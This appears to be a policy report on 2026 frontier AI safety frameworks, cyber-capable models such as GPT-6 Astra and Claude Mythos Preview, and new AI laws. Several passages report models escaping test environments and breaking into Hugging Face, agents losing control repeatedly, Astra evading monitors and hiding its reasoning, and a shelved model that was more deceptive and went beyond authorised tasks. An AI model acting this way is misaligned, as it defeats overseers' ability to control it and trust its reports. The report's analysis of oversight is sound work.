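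Anthropic turned the old policy's requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot promise to follow them alone. For itself, it set public goals for improving its safeguards and promised a Risk Report every three to six months. A report needs outside review only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from it that readers could not judge its conclusions. METR's review of the February report was therefore voluntary. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still approve the reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, must also approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous anyway.

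### A higher threshold for research

The February policy also replaced the threshold that Anthropic had expected its models to cross soon. To cross the new threshold, a model had to be able to fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, leading research teams. Anthropic's working definition was the ability to fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

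Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the fourth revision in less than five months, defines the threshold more precisely. A model crosses it if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic will also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, automated research plausibly explains much of the increase, and further acceleration seems likely.

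Doubling the speed of progress is much harder than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, developers normally increase their computing power threefold in a year and also become three times as efficient at using it, so their effective computing power grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years in one would mean a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. AI researchers can invent more efficient methods, but they may not be able to build data centres any faster. If computing power still grows only threefold, efficiency has to improve by a factor of

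81/3 = 27 = 3 × 3 × 3,

which is three normal years of improvement in one. In this example, AI could double the pace of efficiency gains and still leave the threshold uncrossed, since the overall factor would be only 3 × 9 = 27.

There are good arguments for the new threshold. Anthropic feared crossing the old one mainly because that might lead to runaway progress, and the new one measures progress directly. It also answers METR's objection, since a large enough acceleration now counts even if people still direct the research. But Anthropic may not be able to recognise a doubling until some of it has already happened. The policy also allows the company to act on a doubling it expects, but that forecast would again depend on its staff's judgement. METR had recommended tracking earlier signs, such as spending on research and the efficiency of new algorithms.

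Nothing published shows that Anthropic raised the threshold to avoid the consequences of crossing the old one. It had already met the requirements of AI R&D-4, so it had little to gain from avoiding them. Still, Anthropic raised the threshold while its models were improving, which allowed it to keep reporting that they had not crossed it.

The company also raised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, which had covered models that could "significantly help" capable attackers. It now covers models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, of whom there may be only hundreds in the world. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its models might significantly help capable attackers but said they did not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The new wording is clearer,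 but the models might well have met the old threshold.

### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August. Claude was by then writing a large majority of the new code in the company's products and systems, and Anthropic thought this had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. According to a Benzinga story on Webull, the company raised its rating of the risk from automated research from "very low" in February to low, and was less confident about how much AI was speeding up its work. The speed estimate is hard to reconcile with February's survey, in which the median respondent already felt twice as productive. Either staff had overestimated the effect, or faster individual work had not sped up the whole research process by the same amount.

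Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from models with harmful goals from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It thought its arguments would probably still support the lower rating, but chose the higher one because of the uncertainty. The company disclosed Model 2, an unreleased model somewhat more capable than its best released model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company did not plan to release Model 2, but was not slowing development broadly.

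The most serious disclosure concerned the filters Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talked to the models and rated their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logs that would have revealed the problem. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 someone planning an attack could probably have been hired by one of the companies that employed the contractors.

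Anthropic later used a Claude model to search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to misuse the models. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world danger, but that similar problems had become more likely. It also raised its February rating of this risk from very low to low, because the earlier report had not considered these platforms.

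In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained a key that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks, including about two weeks when they could use Claude Mythos Preview without the biological filters. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

Anthropic deserves credit for these disclosures, since outsiders could hardly have discovered the missing filters. The disclosures also show that an outside reviewer can do little about a problem the company has not noticed. METR reviewed only the February report's section on automated research, but even a reviewer of the biological section would have had no reason to ask about platforms the report did not mention.

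For the August report, Anthropic asked its own model, Claude Mythos 5, to check whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything. The model had access to internal messages, documents and code, and took 24 minutes. Its review began by acknowledging the conflict of interest. It described the draft as candid and largely faithful but called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about the model's goals. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not address all of them before releasing the report. Such a review can catch omissions that a person would take weeks to find, but it is weak evidence of independence because Anthropic trained the reviewer and chose what it could see.

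The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an outside review of these reports but had not done so as of August, The Next Web reported. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that the trustees should at least request one next time. They may have had good reasons to wait, but requesting a review takes little effort, and the report before them corrected a rating that Anthropic had published only six months earlier.

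### Revised safety goals in October 2026

In October Anthropic updated its public safety goals, with mixed results. It had finished an automated system for attacking its own biological filters more than two months early, and the system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons. It had moved the deadline for an experiment with extremely secure research systems from May to September, then built prototypes without equally strong physical security. It retired a goal on checking that its models follow their written principles, partly because one check had found nothing new. Anthropic still considered it plausible that its models could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of leading research teams as soon as early 2027. It planned to publish proposals on embedding outside evaluators and on how governments could control the pace of AI development.

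Anthropic does not treat its safety goals as hard commitments, but it says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it. It also publishes each change and the reasons for it, so outsiders can see which goals it has postponed or dropped.

The planned proposal on pace responds to the danger that automated research could speed up AI progress so much that governance or safety measures cannot keep up. Anthropic promised that by 15 January 2027 it would publish either the proposal or an explanation of why it had decided against one.

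A developer might find it hard to slow down by itself. Suppose it waits 10 days before using each new model for its own research. If the new model makes research 20% faster than the old one did, the developer loses 10 × 0.2 = 2 days of research at the old speed. If the model makes research twice as fast, the loss is 10 days. The loss therefore grows with the ability that Anthropic considers dangerous, so the developer would be most tempted to skip the wait when it mattered most. A rule that also bound its competitors would not remove this loss, but waiting would no longer put the developer behind them.

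## Cyberattack ability in models from OpenAI and Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was too good at breaking into software. In August OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra for the same reason. Unlike most companies in the earlier cases, both postponed sales because of their own test results, though they also found ways to keep selling in the meantime.

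### One skill for attack and defence

Every large program contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider crash it, read its data or take control of it. Security engineers call such a mistake a vulnerability and a working method of using it an exploit. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no fix exists. An engineer has to find a vulnerability before fixing it, and may write an exploit to prove that it is serious. An attacker does the same work and then uses the exploit, so a request for a model's help often looks the same whether it comes from an engineer or an attacker.

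Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. The model found another flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting it. The maintainers of both programs have fixed the flaws, but a criminal with the same model would have had no reason to report them.

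Developers cannot easily leave hacking ability out of a model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute thinks this ability increasingly comes as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy. Customers pay for both. Developers therefore use filters as well as trained refusals, and give approved security teams a version that refuses less.

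### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for cyber ability. A model reaches High if it removes an existing obstacle to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

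OpenAI may sell a High model once it has secured the model against theft and built safeguards against misuse. Before using the model widely inside the company, it also needs safeguards against the model causing harm on its own initiative. For a Critical model, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards and security such a model requires. The framework did not specify them, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out this gap and argued that the framework was not much of a commitment. The halt is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI writes the standard for ending it and judges whether it has met that standard.

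OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or a designee, appoints the group's members for one-year terms, makes the final decision and can decide without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI brings in outside testers if it thinks a model warrants them and suitable testers are available.

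OpenAI reorganised the staff who do this work in the summer of 2026, shortly before it had to assess Astra. Its head of safety systems left, and the safety teams began reporting to a vice-president of research and safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The chief research officer, Mark Chen, said this would involve safety staff earlier and more directly in decisions about models. Critics replied that a team inside the research department has less power to delay a product. In August, an OECD incident database also recorded that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team (OECD, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, 2026).

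Another clause lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Fortune reported that critics singled out this clause in 2025.

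The reasoning resembles Anthropic's case for giving up its promise to pause. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm. The duty to announce any change is also valuable, because outsiders could object. But the last condition would let OpenAI weaken its safeguards a lot. If they scored 80 on some scale and a careless rival's scored 20, OpenAI could drop to 21 and still meet the condition. OpenAI would also be the one to judge whether the overall risk had grown. It did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra.

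### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview to spend 24 hours checking its behaviour before letting staff use it widely, the first time it had done so with any model. Staff began using it on 24 February 2026. In the weeks before the April announcement, the model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human guidance.

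On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive work. Those with access at launch included eleven outside partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. Other customers could still buy Anthropic's less capable models.

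Anthropic states in a footnote to the model's system card that its decision to restrict the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The company restricted a valuable product voluntarily, which reflects well on its judgement in this case. But it could have sold the model to everyone without breaking its policy, so outsiders cannot rely on the policy to produce the same decision next time.

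The AI Security Institute confirmed that Mythos Preview was unusual. The model was the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, though it succeeded in only three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview. On the hardest set of separate hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Today. OpenAI rated no model before Astra above High, the level at which its framework permits sales with safeguards, so the two companies treated similar abilities differently.

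A short head start limits what a restricted release can achieve, because flaws take time to repair after they are found. In May Anthropic wrote that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck. If engineers can repair 500 a week, 10,000 flaws would take 20 weeks, and 8,500 would still be open if attackers got an equally good model after three. Safeguards on the rival model would lengthen the head start, but a single company's restraint would not lengthen it much.

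In June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. A week later, nine weeks after the original announcement, the company launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use that passed some requests to a weaker model. In October it set up three levels of access for security professionals, with fewer filters for those who qualify. The restriction had become a way of selling different versions to different customers, which seems a sensible way to handle a skill with both good and bad uses.

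### Astra's four-week delay

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen its security.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and it published that conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Meta, by contrast, banned advertisers only when it was at least 95% sure they were committing fraud. OpenAI acted because it could not exclude the danger, which is the safer approach when an ability might cause a catastrophe.

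OpenAI stopped internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model that involved tools, but it did not halt development entirely. The framework is too vague to settle whether a full halt was required. A strict reader might say it was, since on 18 August OpenAI was still rewriting the document that was supposed to specify the Critical safeguards. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet rated Astra Critical and that it had set new security requirements for the work that continued.

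The slowdown kept OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also estimates that monitoring took computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used. But by OpenAI's account, the two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, so the slowdown was a response to both an accident and the assessment of Astra.

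Meanwhile, OpenAI kept selling its existing models. On 10 August it introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol for defenders it had vetted (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). Security firms had complained that the ordinary models refused too much of their work.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found two zero-days and used them. In separate expert-led trials, it broke into a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

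Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after its first warning. A limited group of organisations received it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. It acknowledged that its safeguards would also block some legitimate defensive work.

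The Critical rating therefore did not keep Astra off the market. OpenAI released it because it judged that the safeguards had reduced the risk enough, and the evidence for that is harder to assess than the evidence of what Astra can do. On OpenAI's set of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made *n* attempts would succeed at least once with probability

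1 − 0.915^*n*,

which passes 50% at the eighth attempt. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses filters and can ban accounts, so a persistent attacker would do worse than this. Still, a high refusal rate alone offers little protection against someone who keeps trying.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user. In simulated tasks that tempted a model to attack the surrounding security systems, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Monitors read the reasoning a model writes as it works, and Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. It also sometimes evaded the monitors when researchers told it to. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but monitoring was one of the safeguards it had based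 the release on.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in September. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to The Wall Street Journal, the tests had found more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) presents the delay as part of a wider debate about how fast AI is advancing.

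Cyberattack ability differed from the indicator that had slowed Astra. Customers will pay more for a model that is better at finding security flaws, but few want one that lies to them or does things they did not authorise. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra protected OpenAI's product as well as the public, and the company could keep selling GPT-6 Astra. The decision may still have been difficult, because a model that ignores limits can finish more tasks and OpenAI was losing a planned upgrade in a fast-moving market.

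About seven weeks later, in mid-November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. The company again rated Astra Critical and sold it with safeguards. It also said that month that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases. A company that withholds a model can have a better one ready to sell within weeks, so shelving a model costs less than cancelling a product in most other industries.

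### What the UK institute tested

The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, offers an outside check on OpenAI's ratings. The institute's staff had worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to build a simulated network called Zero Energy, which belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The designers followed good security practice and did not plant a way in, so a model had to find one.

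Building the network took five months, and the institute expected it to resist AI models for some time. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, and its median cost was $168.

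The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the designers had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the result does not mean a user of the public version could break into a real company. If the runs were independent, twelve successes out of twelve put the true success rate on Zero Energy above 0.05^(1/12), or about 78%, at 95% confidence. They are weak evidence about a network with a different design.

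The results fit OpenAI's ratings well. The two models that OpenAI rated Critical succeeded on Zero Energy, and the one it rated High failed. The institute said this supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. Zero Energy closely resembles the second part of the Critical definition, which concerns new attacks on well-protected targets. The other part requires success against many critical systems in the real world, which a single simulated network cannot test.

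*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a sharp but less complete improvement. On a set of challenges involving real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% to 17% at each level. Neither model solved any of the hardest, "Elite" challenges. This is some reason to doubt that Astra can defeat every well-protected target, though a model can meet the definition of Critical without doing so.

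The institute did not test Anthropic's models, so its study does not directly compare the two companies. It published its results nearly three months after GPT-6 Astra went on sale. It switched the safeguards off, so it checked OpenAI's answer to the easier question of what the models can do. Whether OpenAI should have sold them depends on the safeguards. The NCSC urged organisations to reassess their resilience immediately (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

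### Why the companies held back

Sincere caution would explain most of these decisions, though other motives would have produced some of the same behaviour. OpenAI gave up computing power and research time, and announced that its own product might be dangerous. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign.

A reputation for dangerous ability can help sell a model, since a security team may well want one that its developer considers too powerful for everyone else. Project Glasswing gave some of the world's largest technology companies access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI had confidentially filed for a stock market listing, and it hired its new head of revenue from the cybersecurity company Wiz, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. If the warnings had been mostly advertising, outside tests should have found the models less impressive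 than their developers claimed, but the UK institute found the opposite. The research group Epoch AI was more cautious about Mythos Preview in June, finding a real jump in its ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

Marketing is also a poor explanation for the measures inside OpenAI, because a company can attract attention by announcing that a model is dangerous without delaying its largest training run. The marketing value probably made the restrictions easier to announce and may have influenced how the companies described them.

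Fear of lawsuits fits OpenAI's timing better. Its models had just broken into Hugging Face's systems, and a second break-in would have been hard to excuse. Forty-two state attorneys general were also investigating OpenAI, although The Next Web describes their subpoena as covering advertising, user data and internal policies. Fear of lawsuits explains less about Anthropic, which restricted Mythos Preview months before OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

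The government may also have influenced the companies' decisions. The Trump administration was developing a process for reviewing models before release, and it briefed companies on a draft the same week OpenAI announced Astra's delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration. Anthropic had discussed Mythos Preview with US officials and consulted the government before expanding Project Glasswing. None of this amounts to an order, but companies that expect government review have a reason to look responsible before it starts.

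Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, suggested another motive for the pause. He thought OpenAI was making a genuine effort, but that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that several senior safety staff had already left. Anthropic said it did not need a pause on its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards.

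These motives all favoured some restraint, so the decisions of 2026 cannot show which mattered most. The restraint was also fairly cheap. Both companies kept their older models on sale, supplied versions with fewer restrictions to approved defenders, and released a model of the restricted class to the public within about nine weeks. The delay could still have lost them customers to a rival, since GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview in less time than OpenAI held Astra back. But neither company has yet had to choose between breaking its safety rules and giving up a leading model for a year.

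### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. He wrote that the company's "culture is broken" and that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He thought the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wanted AI developers to be as rigorous as operators of nuclear plants.

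His main argument was that OpenAI's habit of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures were growing as the models became more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that he cited the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security measures and slows down when necessary.

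OpenAI's account of the break-in supports Robinson. Before the break-in, the company monitored the training and internal use it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model used tools. It extended the monitoring afterwards. Astra is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI delayed that model before it had harmed anyone. But it did so within weeks of a serious failure by other models, when the danger was unusually easy to see.

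## Legal duties and outside audits for AI developers

When OpenAI delayed Astra in August 2026, it was applying a safety framework that it had written and could rewrite. Some of these frameworks now have legal force. The European Union and California require developers of the most advanced models to have one, and New York will from January 2027. In all three places, the developer still chooses its own capability thresholds.

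### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025.

A voluntary Code of Practice details how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing it, and must then send the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it must show compliance by other means.

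Under the Code's safety chapter, every signatory must assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is close to persuasion, which OpenAI had dropped from its Preparedness Framework about three months before the Code appeared. For each danger, the signatory defines measurable risk tiers and justifies which ones it considers acceptable.

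Signatories must also have qualified outsiders test their models. A company can skip this if the model is no more dangerous than one already fully assessed, or if it looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. The company sends its full framework and the report on each model to the AI Office, but the public gets only summaries, and only where publishing them helps to assess or reduce the risks. The Code also forbids retaliation against staff who take concerns about these risks to the authorities. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower law has also covered breaches of the AI Act.

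That month the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. According to The Next Web, it can evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the duty to reduce risks is in the Act itself, the Commission could in principle penalise a company that had followed a weak framework exactly. It has taken a similar approach under the Digital Services Act, where it preliminarily found Meta's and TikTok's risk assessments inadequate.

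### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for dealing with "catastrophic risks", meaning incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report with each new model and disclose in it how far outside evaluators took part, but they do not have to involve any.

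The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes California's approach as "trust but verify". Much of the verifying depends on the companies' own staff. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous reporting channel. Staff in other jobs rely on California's general whistleblower law.

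California's SB 53 requires companies to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI lobbied against the bill before it passed. In August 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, it asked California to go further and require developers to monitor models during training and testing.

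New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and it does not require outside testing either. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that the state's public records law will not apply to these reports, so readers of a published framework may never learn that it failed. The definition of an incident includes a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in is not known to have hurt anyone, so a similar event might not count on that ground.

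According to IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher, anyone may report an incident to New York's new oversight office, but only the attorney general can enforce the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). None of the Act's ten section headings mentions whistleblowers. Employees will depend mainly on the state's labour law, which protects workers who report lawbreaking or a serious danger to the public.

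Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time employee of New York's AI oversight office in September 2026, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office opened registration for developers on 10 November and that the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act a week later. Illinois has a similar law that takes effect in 2027. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI bill, though OpenAI and Anthropic both support one, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*.

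Thresholds based on computing power will weaken as developers become more efficient. Suppose a model needs 2 × 10^26 operations to reach a dangerous ability, and developers become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example. A year later, a new model could reach the same ability with about 7 × 10^25 operations, which would put it outside both American laws. After three years, it would take about 7 × 10^24 operations, which is also below the EU's threshold, although the Commission can designate smaller models individually.

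The penalties also differ greatly. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York can fine up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* expressly applies these penalties to a developer that fails to comply with its own framework. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million. In the earlier model, the American fines add very little to *L* and do not grow with *R*.

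### Breaking a framework and writing a weak one

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a company to keep its promises but set few requirements for how demanding those promises must be. Suppose one developer promises to add certain safeguards to any model that scores above 60 on a test of hacking ability, then releases a model that scores 65 without them. Another promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards", considers them at a meeting, and releases a model that scores 95. The second model is more dangerous, but the state can fine only the first developer, which broke the law by breaking a precise promise. A cautious lawyer would advise that developer to make its next framework vaguer. Under SB 53 it would have to publish the change and justify it, which might be embarrassing, but the change would be legal.

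AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can, which is a good reason to leave the details to companies. For example, most of Anthropic's tests of research ability were no longer informative by the time it assessed Opus 4.6, so a law requiring those tests would now be mostly useless. But this is an argument for flexible rules, which a regulator could also write.

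A complaint in February 2026 showed how hard it can be to enforce even a company's own safety commitments. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that it treated as High in cyber ability, although it wrote in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached this level. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required at that level. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that these safeguards were meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

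OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said a model needed the extra safeguards only if it combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report that accompanied the release. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

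Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

OpenAI may well have always intended this interpretation of its rule. But it also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It therefore treated doubt about the model's cyber ability as a reason for caution, but accepted indirect evidence about its autonomy as a reason to leave safeguards out. A rule does little to constrain a company that can decide what the rule means when applying it.

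The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty or ruling over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. Stelling and colleagues had noted two months earlier that the law was unclear about what would count as a violation.

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. The complaint concerned the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published in May to comply with the law. In it, OpenAI promised to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no such tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.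 But that framework has no category for loss of control, one of the four in the newer document. If the tiers exist only in OpenAI's internal files, the public cannot tell whether it kept the promise.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. A nuisance claim concerns the danger a company creates, regardless of what it promised, so a vague framework should protect the company less against such a claim.

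The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its models had escaped from their test environment. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. According to the complaint, OpenAI also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. That count does not measure how serious most of these incidents were, and a company that monitors its models closely will find more of them. Still, the figure became public through a state investigation, not through any report that SB 53 required OpenAI to publish.

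Even California's investigators say they got little information from OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's claim that the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI developer had identified, and that it would keep working constructively with the attorney general's office. The court has not yet tested either account.

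### What outside scoring found

The American laws mostly enforce what companies write, so it matters how much the companies have written. In late 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria they had adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

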